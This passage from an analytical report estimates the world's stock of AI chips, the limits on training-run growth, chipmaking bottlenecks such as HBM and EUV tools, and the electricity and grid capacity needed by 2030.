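| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. The rest served smaller AI companies, openly available models, recommendation systems, robotics, biology and other purposes.

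The OpenAI estimate has the strongest evidence, because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it used: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts these figures into the estimate by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year held the same mix of chips as Nvidia was selling at about that time, with an allowance for installation. The estimate excludes chips that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%. Part of the evidence for the Anthropic estimate is weaker, because it comes from an internal memo by OpenAI, a competitor.

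All of these companies spread their chips over many sites. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100e, under 3% of all the chips sold by then. The compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, somewhat faster than chip sales, so the largest site's share of the world total is rising.

The stock is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. This agrees with the Carnegie Endowment's estimate and suggests that American AI chips would have needed power near the upper end of the 15 to 22 GW range at the end of 2025.

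Customs records miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, much less than a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025, which is 2 million H100e.

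### How long can the leading laboratories outgrow the stock?

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the world's. Josh You of Epoch AI points out that a lab can grow faster than the world total only while it can take over chips, or places in the queue for new ones, from other users.

He illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20%, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would rise by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

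The time is shorter at the October growth rate. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the two companies' stocks still grow fourfold, their share rises by 60% a year. It doubles in 18 months and reaches 80% in just under three years, at the end of 2028.

Their spending is still rising fast enough for this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold at OpenAI. But taking chips from other users is becoming expensive. Rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 when You wrote in May. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second site. If the full amount covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $50,000 a year per H100e, twice the purchase price of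 an H100.

The limit could come well before 80%. The big cloud companies own most of the stock, and they need many of those chips for their own products. Meta, for example, would lose advertising revenue if it rented out the chips that run its recommendation systems. The argument also relies on only two years of growth figures for OpenAI and less for Anthropic, so it is uncertain how fast their shares are rising.

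You does not expect progress to stop when the headroom runs out. Even constant spending would add new chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models. But for the leading laboratories' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks that is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

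### When does a single run reach the limit?

The same reasoning gives a date for training runs. At the H100's 16-bit rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% use, 20 million H100e perform

20 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year

A run that used 20% of the stock of AI chips, or 4 million H100e, for six months could reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is a generous share for a single run, more than twice what OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. The largest run with a published estimate trained Grok 4, which SpaceXAI, then called xAI, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run on 20% of the stock could have been about 50 times as large.

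If runs grow fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, the gap halves every year. The time until it closes is

years = log(50) ÷ log(5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 5.6

which puts the limit in the middle of 2031, counting from the end of 2025. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the stock, unless developers gave them a larger share or more time. Using every chip in the world for a run would postpone the limit by only 2.3 years.

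The gap halves each year, so a twofold error in the stock, the share or the size of the largest run moves the date by one year. Errors in the growth rates can move it much more.

| Changed input | Years from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Chips work at the 8-bit rate | 6.6 |
| Only the 16 million H100e running count | 5.3 |
| Largest run at the end of 2025 is 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6 |
| Runs last two months | 4.1 |
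| Runs grow fourfold a year | 8.3 |
| Runs grow sixfold a year | 4.5 |
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 9.4 |
| Stock grows twofold a year | 4.3 |

With Epoch AI's January growth rate of 3.3-fold, the limit would have come almost four years later. The range for the growth of training runs, fourfold to sixfold a year, has a similar effect, so even a perfect count of today's chips would leave the date uncertain by several years.

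Two of the changed inputs are probably more accurate than the originals. Grok 4 came out about half a year before the end of 2025, and on the fivefold trend the largest run would have doubled to 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of that year. Leading runs have also tended to last about two months rather than six. With both changes, the limit arrives after three years, at the end of 2028. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, in which the share of a run passes 26% between late 2028 and late 2029.

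The original date of 2031 also requires an implausible amount of hardware. By then the stock would be 3.5 billion H100e, 176 times as large as at the end of 2025. Even if chips did 28% more work per watt each year, they would need about 1,300 GW, more than the generating capacity of the United States in 2023. Constraints on production, power or money would probably slow the stock's growth before then, and slower growth would bring the limit closer.

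## How many more chips can be made by a given date?

Sales of AI chips can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if factories can increase output as quickly. Each chip combines parts from a handful of firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the processors by printing circuits on discs of silicon called wafers and cutting each wafer into dozens of dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. Making both processors and memory requires clean rooms and EUV tools, which use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV tools.

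### From wafer to finished chip

The processors come from TSMC's 3-nanometre (nm) and 5 nm processes, two successive generations of manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's published revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nm, and adding roughly a tenth for other manufacturers. This gives a world output of about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about 12% of the 2025 supply. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

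In 2024, Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer output to grow 5% to 20% a year, but it grew about 50% in 2025. Some of that growth probably came from factories that had spare capacity. Even if output stayed at its late-2025 level, total production from 2024 to 2030 would be about 28 million wafers, in the upper half of Epoch AI's projected range of 10 to 37 million.

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre, according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry and earns about 60% of its revenue from that industry and 40% from hedge funds. Those customers pay for early warning of shortages, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise them.

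Memory makers are the furthest behind demand. Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and all three suppliers are effectively sold out. The suppliers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so Patel expects little new space for tools before late 2027 or 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV tools.

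Packaging has expanded much faster because it is a simpler process. Capacity for CoWoS packaging rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

ASML's output limits how quickly chipmakers can equip new factories. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. By October it expected to fall short of demand in both years. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase of ASML's new Eindhoven site will not be complete until 2029.

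| Input | Recent output or capacity | Expected growth | Time to expand | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 3.8 million in 2025 | Up by half in 2025 | 2–3 years for a factory | About 12% in 2025 |
| HBM | $35 billion in 2025 | Shortage expected through 2027 | About 2 years for a factory | Nearly all in late 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at end of 2025 | 90,000–110,000 by end of 2026 | Shorter than for a chip factory | 80–85% at end of 2025 |
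| EUV tools | About 65 in 2026 | About 85 in 2027, perhaps 110 in 2028 | New site from 2029 | No published count |

A check also has to allow for the time a chip spends in production. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before. For a chip sold at the end of June 2030, the wafer has to be ready by late April. Delivery and installation take additional time.

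### The scarcest input

Every chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so whichever is in shortest supply limits the number of finished chips. If there are enough processors for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, manufacturers can finish 6 million, and doubling the packaging capacity would not increase that number.

A chip's design affects which input runs short. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200, so the same supply of memory is enough for about half as many B300s. But each B300 has 2.5 times the computing capacity, so switching all the memory from H200s to B300s would give about 20% more computing capacity in total.

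Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023 and 2024. In late 2024, the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, its advanced packaging. Their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded that output. Memory then became the tightest input, and in the second half of 2025 the same four companies bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold.

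The sold-out suppliers and the customers' offers to pay for new lines are better evidence of a memory shortage than the HBM share is. Epoch AI compares packaging use with TSMC's capacity, so a lower share can indicate spare capacity. For memory, it compares AI companies' purchases with total HBM sales, and those companies would account for nearly all sales even in a glut. American export controls also raised their share by closing the Chinese market.

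Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process. Patel considers clean rooms the main limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027, and expects EUV tools to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. In 2024, Epoch AI based its forecast of chip production on packaging and memory. Those were the right inputs for 2025 but may be the wrong ones for 2030, because by then the inputs that limit production today will have had the longest time to attract investment.

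### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

Chipmakers can supply more AI chips without building new factories by making fewer chips for other products. They have plenty of room to do this for processors. If AI's share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from 12% to 50%, AI designers would have about four times as many wafers from the same factories. A single customer can buy most of a process's output, as Apple did in 2023 when it bought around 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output. Apple is now moving to 2 nm, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have about 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027.

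The exchange is less favourable for memory, because a wafer made into HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as one made into ordinary memory (DRAM). But phones, PCs and other consumer devices still use more than half of all memory, and rising prices are pushing some of them out of the market. Patel estimates that the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. Cheaper phones have thinner margins, so their makers are less able to absorb such an increase. SemiAnalysis projects that phone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

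If the 300 million phones lost in 2026 would have had 6 gigabytes of memory each, they would have used 1.8 billion gigabytes in total. The wafers needed for that much ordinary memory could instead make roughly 450 to 600 million gigabytes of HBM. That is enough for 1.6 to 2.1 million B300s, or 4 to 5 million H100e, about as much compute as the world bought in the last quarter of 2025. The actual gain would be smaller if the lost phones were mostly cheap models with less memory.

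Patel also says that almost no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs. That is hard to reconcile with his own projection of phone sales and with the 12% share of wafers, although that share has probably risen since 2025.

Reallocation eventually runs out. Raising AI's share of leading-edge wafers from 12% to 100% would multiply its supply by eight, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would use that up in a little over two years. Better designs would extend this by getting more computing from each wafer. Chipmakers also cannot move capacity freely between products, since a factory equipped for memory cannot switch to processors quickly.

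### A ceiling of 200 GW a year

Patel uses the number of EUV tools to estimate the most AI chips the world could make in 2030. He starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips: about 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers. The 3 nm wafers therefore need 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Since there are so few 5 nm wafers, the total implies roughly five passes for each DRAM wafer.

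Patel assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

He rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. He expects ASML to add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which brings the total to about 700:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW of AI chips a year

These gigawatts are the power the computing equipment itself draws. Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and electrical losses, so the chips made in one such year would need 240 to 260 GW of supply.

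The ceiling is far above present production, which Patel estimates at 20 to 30 GW a year. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making that much would occupy 70 to 105 tools, between a quarter and two-fifths of those in use. This estimate of AI's share is rough because it applies the figure for Rubin to the different chips on sale in 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. That is about a quarter of the ceiling, so the plan is feasible on its own. But Elon Musk wants 100 GW a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together the four would need about 256 GW a year, which exceeds the ceiling. If the ceiling is right, at least one of these plans must fail or be delayed.

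### How firm is the ceiling?

The estimate of 200 GW assigns every EUV tool to AI, including those that now make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. It also counts tools delivered during 2030 as if they worked the whole year. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Excluding the 100 tools delivered in 2030 lowers the upper limit to about 170 GW.

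| Changed assumption | Ceiling in 2030 (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI gets half of all EUV capacity | 100 |
| Tools delivered in 2030 don't count | 170 |
| ASML makes 65 tools in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year after that | 215 |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year until 2030 | 245 |
| Every tool works 13% faster | 225 |
| Tools expose 115 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 305 |

The speed of the tools is the most uncertain input. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and will introduce a model rated at 260 in early 2027. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the current rating. Many tools in use are older and slower, and he says he left out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. At the current rated speed, 700 tools could support more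 than 600 GW a year.

Wafer production in 2025 suggests that 75 passes an hour is closer to the truth than 230. Even if each of the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers needed 20 passes, the total would have been 77 million. At Patel's speed of 75 an hour, 250 tools can do about 148 million passes a year, which leaves nearly half for memory and other chips. At 230 an hour, those wafers would have taken up only a sixth of the tools' time, and chipmakers would have had little reason to queue for more tools unless memory took up most of the rest.

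The count of 65 excludes High-NA, ASML's newest type of tool, which prints finer patterns. High-NA is unlikely to change the result much by 2030. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has begun using it in volume production, but only for some layers of some processors. TSMC, the chipmaker that matters most for AI, plans to adopt it in 2030 or 2031.

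Chipmakers would need more than EUV tools. Making 200 GW of Rubin chips would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, six times the rate at the end of 2025, and 34 million DRAM wafers a year. Even if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each made a million wafers a month, as Patel thinks they may, these chips would use almost all of them. The clean rooms for this production would have to be under construction by about 2028.

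### From gigawatts to computing power

Gigawatts are an awkward unit for a limit set by silicon supply, because the power drawn by a given area of chip can change. AI chips now draw roughly one watt per square millimetre. Patel suggests that doubling this, with more elaborate cooling, might give 20% more performance. The ceiling in gigawatts would then double, but the world's computing capacity would rise by only 20%. While silicon is the limit, a chip that does more work per watt raises that capacity only if it also does more work per wafer.

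If both improve at the pace Epoch AI assumed for energy efficiency in 2024, one H100e would need about 425 watts in 2030, a quarter of what an H100 needs. 200 GW would then supply about 470 million H100e a year. At that rate, factories would need seven weeks to make the world stock of 62 million that the 2030 training run requires.

The growth of chip sales, however, fails the same test. The world bought about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 500 million in 2029 and 1.3 billion in 2030, nearly three times the ceiling. Growth would therefore have to slow by about 2029, even if AI had every EUV tool in the world. The slowdown would have to come about nine months earlier if AI had only half of the tools, and could come about nine months later if the tools worked twice as fast as Patel assumes.

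### Older processes and ordinary memory

Designers could avoid the shortage of EUV tools by using 7 nm factories, which can print chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools. Patel's interviewer proposed this and guessed that it might add 50 or 100 GW. He said that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and that the much newer B100 performs only about three times as many.

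Patel replied that counting operations understates the difference. Developers run large models across many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He puts the performance gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations at about 20-fold for two large Chinese models generating 100 tokens a second per user, although the chips' arithmetic rates differ only two- or threefold. But Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing, so the example is better evidence of the value of better connections than of the limits of 7 nm. Designers could give a new 7 nm chip some of those improvements. Patel accepts that they might turn to 7 nm if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power.

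Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would give three to four times as many bits per wafer but deliver data far more slowly. One HBM4 stack, the type Rubin uses, delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the chip's edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, so the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. That would be acceptable for some jobs, such as an agent working overnight, but Patel sees little demand for slow models. 3D DRAM is a better prospect, because it stacks memory cells vertically and would get many more bits from each EUV pass. However, the industry expects it around the end of the decade, too late to count on for 2030.

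### Machines that exist and machines still to be ordered

A ceiling based on the EUV tools already in use is much firmer than one that depends on future deliveries. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 250 to 300 tools that Patel counted in March 2026 could support 71 to 86 GW a year. In late 2025, factories were making leading-edge wafers at a rate of about 4.3 million a year, which at 61,000 wafers per gigawatt would also support about 71 GW a year. Both estimates assume that all of this capacity goes to AI, and the wafer estimate treats 5 nm wafers as equivalent to 3 nm wafers.

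The number of tools for 2027 is nearly settled because ASML has little time to build more than it plans. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with analysts, the company plans its increases for 2027 and 2028 without new clean rooms. Larger increases may need the site that opens from 2029. Until then, ASML can sell faster models and upgrades for installed tools.

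The ceiling for 2030 depends on orders that customers have yet to place. Patel thought that even very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. Seven months later, ASML's plans implied about 110 in 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2030. Patel's 2030 estimate relied on predicting investment decisions that companies were already revising.

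ASML's suppliers are a bigger obstacle to building more tools than money is. The 3.5 tools needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion, so AI companies could afford to pay far more for each tool. But ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, some with very few specialised workers. Each tool needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people work on them at Zeiss, a German optics company. He also says suppliers remember earlier slumps and plan for less demand than AI companies expect.

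A company's announced capacity can overstate its future output. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted capacity for 90 EUV tools a year by 2025, but doubted that it would ship that many or find buyers for them. ASML shipped 44 in 2025.

### China's separate supply

Export restrictions keep EUV tools out of China, so the 200 GW excludes the chips Chinese factories can make without them. Chinese chipmakers produce 7 nm chips with DUV tools, mostly from ASML, and Huawei puts two processor dies in one package to make up for weaker manufacturing. Patel expects China to build its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that figure a wild guess. He also expects China to have working EUV tools by then, but not mass production. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to large-scale use.

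High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Chinese production sooner. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before American controls closed off the trade. If each chip uses eight stacks, that is enough for fewer than 900,000 chips, close to the 800,000 or so that Huawei made in 2025. Once such stockpiles run out, more DUV tools will not lead to more finished AI chips unless Chinese firms can also make enough HBM. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, already lags far behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest in the world, with just 7% of its computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate.

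## Is there enough electricity, and how do wind and solar change the sum?

A data centre that draws 1 GW all this year leaves no less electricity for next year, because electricity is not a stock that customers can use up. Supply depends on equipment, including power stations, transmission lines, electrical transformers, turbines on order and grid connections. Anyone checking an AI forecast has to estimate how much of that equipment will be working by the forecast's date.

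Developers can build a data centre faster than utilities can build most of the infrastructure that supplies its electricity. The times below come from two articles on the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in November. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the times for solar and wind farms, and Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* gives the rest.

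| Equipment | Time to build or deliver |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years |
| Solar or wind farm | 1–5 years |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years, up from 6–12 months |
| High-voltage line or substation | About 4–6 years |
| Expansion of a whole grid | 10–15 years |

A developer who starts a data centre in January 2028 could open it in early 2030. But if the site needs a new high-voltage line, work on the line would need to have begun between 2024 and 2026.

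Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) also gives an IEA count of more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting for grid connections worldwide. Adding this figure to future supply would be a mistake, because it includes large consumers of electricity as well as power stations and batteries.

### From chips to gigawatts

Few companies publish how much electricity their AI hardware uses, so analysts work it out from the number of chips. For one H100, the calculation is:

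700 W × 1.79 × 1.2 × 0.65 ≈ 980 W

The 700 watts are the chip's rated power, the most it should draw. Multiplying by 1.79 adds the rest of the server, and multiplying by 1.2 adds cooling and electrical losses, which gives 1,500 watts at full load. The last factor is utilisation, which averages about 65% of the maximum because chips spend part of their time idle or waiting for data.

*Artificial intelligence* (De Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in *Joule*, applied these factors to an estimate of the world's AI chips. De Vries-Gao started from TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging, because analysts broadly agree on its size and nearly all leading AI chips need it. TSMC could package about 327,000 wafers in 2024, of which Nvidia used 158,000. He set aside 43,000 of Nvidia's wafers for the new Blackwell chips, which left 115,000, enough for 3.3 million Hoppers at 29 chips per wafer. Adding the other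 chips that Nvidia and AMD could have made in 2023 and 2024 brought the total rated power to 3.8 GW.

Nvidia and AMD had used only 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity. If the rest went into chips with similar power needs, the chips' total power demand was 6.7 GW, or 12 GW with servers. Adjusting for cooling and utilisation gives an average draw of 9.4 GW, or 5.3 GW for Nvidia and AMD alone. Over the whole of 2025, this hardware would use 46 to 82 TWh, excluding chips made that year. De Vries-Gao projected that the average draw could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025 if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again.

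His method counts chips that could have left the packaging line, not chips in use. It gives about 4.1 million Hoppers by the end of 2024, while Nvidia's chief executive put shipments outside China at 4 million as late as October 2025. Sales to China or chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped may explain the difference.

Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate starts from sales instead, and puts all the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. The 30 GW is the draw with every chip at full power, whereas de Vries-Gao's 23 GW is an average. Without the adjustments for overheads and utilisation, his projection comes to about 16 GW of rated chip power and Epoch AI's estimate to 12 GW. It is not surprising that his figure is a third higher, since he was projecting production half a year ahead and had to assume that Google's chips use as much power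 per packaging wafer as Nvidia's.

The 30 GW can fairly be compared with New York's peak because both are maximums. Multiplying it by the hours in a year would overstate the electricity used, giving 263 TWh, more than half of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. At 65% utilisation the figure is 171 TWh, and the true total for 2025 was lower still because many of the chips arrived late in the year.

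The same gap between capacity and use appears across the industry. Tom's Hardware reports that the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW. They used an average of 55 GW in 2025, or 46% of that, although some of the capacity opened only in 2026. Owners often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and add servers over time. Rated capacity is therefore the right figure for testing whether there are enough power stations and grid connections, which have to meet maximum demand, while average use is right for fuel and yearly totals.

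### What 2030 requires

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. By November the agency expected 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity.

The IEA had already lowered this projection to allow for shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, so a forecaster who used it as the demand figure would almost certainly find enough supply. It is more useful to calculate how much growth in computing the projection allows. The IEA expects another 120 GW of data centres by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. On the present trend, AI chips will need about 50 GW by the end of 2026. Adding the 90 GW for AI gives a total of about 140 GW in 2030, up from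 30 GW at the end of 2025.

That is power growth of 36% a year. Computing can grow faster because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips do 40% more work per watt each year, and records for single sites suggest almost the same rate. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that power capacity there has doubled every ten months, which implies 43% more computing per watt each year. If computing per watt rises 40% a year, the power growth in the IEA's outlook would allow the world's AI computing stock to grow about 1.9-fold a year.

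The stock of AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until the end of 2030, the chips would need roughly 545 GW, nearly four times the amount in the IEA's outlook, and they would pass 140 GW in 2028. At twofold growth they would need about 180 GW, which is much closer to the outlook. So anyone whose forecast relies on 2.5-fold growth to 2030 must explain where several hundred extra gigawatts will come from.

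Individual training runs are easier to power. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, assuming that the power of the largest runs grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Demand could be higher mainly because developers who will not train for longer may add chips instead. The study did not model supply in detail, so it cannot show that supplying 16 GW is feasible.

Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026. Once complete, they should have about 50 GW. A run at the lower end of the range, 4 GW, would use 8% of that, so it looks feasible on sites already under construction. A run at the upper end, 16 GW, would use 32%, so one developer would need to control and connect about a third of these sites, or the equivalent in new ones.

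A single site might even be enough. The largest site had about 1 GW of power in November 2026, excluding cooling. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 4 GW in mid-2028 and 7 GW in early 2029. But Ostrovsky notes that 7 GW is the generating capacity of the largest American power station, so much bigger sites would have to draw on several.

The world total doesn't show how much electricity supply differs between countries. American generation has barely grown in decades, so it will need to grow faster to supply the data centres there. By August 2026 developers had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much as the European Union's total gas-fired capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

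China is already expanding its electricity supply at the necessary scale. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the IEA's forecast that Chinese demand will rise by about 2,600 TWh by 2030. If supply keeps up, China will add about 520 TWh every year, which is as much as the annual consumption of all the world's data centres is likely to grow in five years. China's data centres are unlikely to face a national power shortage before they run short of advanced chips.

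### Four gigawatts of panels for one gigawatt of chips

Wind and solar farms renew their supply every day, but their rated capacity says little about how much they produce. The capacity factor is a plant's average output divided by its maximum. With a capacity factor of 25%, a steady load of 1 GW needs

1 GW ÷ 0.25 = 4 GW of solar panels

and those panels produce 24 GWh on an average day, exactly what the load uses.

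However, the chips also need electricity at night, when the panels produce none. If the sun shines for ten hours, the chips use 10 GWh directly and batteries have to store the other 14 GWh. Because batteries lose some of the energy they store, the owner needs slightly more than 4 GW of panels.

Bad weather requires much more storage. In a week when the panels produce half their usual output, the load is short by 12 GWh a day. The week's total shortfall of 84 GWh is six times the overnight storage. The owner could instead double the panels to 8 GW, which would produce enough even at half output but waste much of the power in good weather. A gas plant would also fill the gap, but it would need enough turbines to supply almost the whole load during a long dark spell, so the panels would save fuel but not reduce the number of turbines.

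Adding wind helps because it often blows at night, although some weeks are calm. Without batteries, Patel would count on only about 15% of a wind farm's maximum power. This figure differs from the capacity factor, which measures average output, because a wind farm with a good yearly average can still produce almost nothing on the evening when the grid needs it most.

Planned storage is small by comparison. The IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly because AI servers can change their power use by more than half of rated capacity within a second. If each battery could run for four hours, they would hold 80 to 100 GWh, enough to carry a solar-powered load of only 6 or 7 GW through the night.

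The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that annual renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh every year, with solar providing over 600 TWh of the increase. One year's increase is almost twice the demand that data centres are likely to add between 2025 and 2030, so a check that held renewable output at its 2025 level would miss a large amount of new supply. But Down To Earth puts the growth of total electricity demand at about 1,100 TWh a year, so data centres will compete with factories, cars and air conditioners for all of the new supply. Data centres account for only about a tenth of the growth in demand to 2030.

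Electricity contracts can also make renewable supply look more useful than it is. A company that matches its use over a year buys as many megawatt-hours from wind and solar farms as its data centres consume, regardless of when the farms generate them. With no batteries, the 4 GW of panels match 100% of use over the year but at most 42% hour by hour, because the sun shines for only ten hours in 24. Other power stations still have to supply the full gigawatt every night.

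Tom's Hardware, citing IEA figures, reports that renewables make up nearly half of data centres' power purchase agreements, while coal and gas provide closer to 60% of the electricity data centres use. Matching yearly electricity use with renewable purchases can help pay for new wind and solar farms, but a check on whether chips can run in 2030 should use hourly supply.

### Enough for the year, too little at the peak

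A yearly total doesn't show when and where power runs short. For example, a region's power stations might be able to supply 11 GW, while its customers use 6 GW on average and 10 GW on the hottest afternoon of the year. Adding a data centre with a steady load of 2 GW would raise annual demand from 53 to 70 TWh, well below the 96 TWh the stations could generate. But on the hottest afternoon, demand would reach 12 GW, and the region would be 1 GW short.

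Asianet Newsable reports that in each of Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand the grid can currently support. The IEA does not expect developers to build all the planned capacity.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, compare the expected electricity demand of six large technology companies in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland and exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, but stays below 0.10 in Texas and Japan. Texas appears to have ample capacity in their study but looks overloaded in the IEA's, mainly because they project what a few companies will use, while the IEA counts what all developers have proposed. Their projections are also fairly speculative, because they used language models to infer likely sites from company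 reports, policy documents and news, and assumed growth rates for each company.

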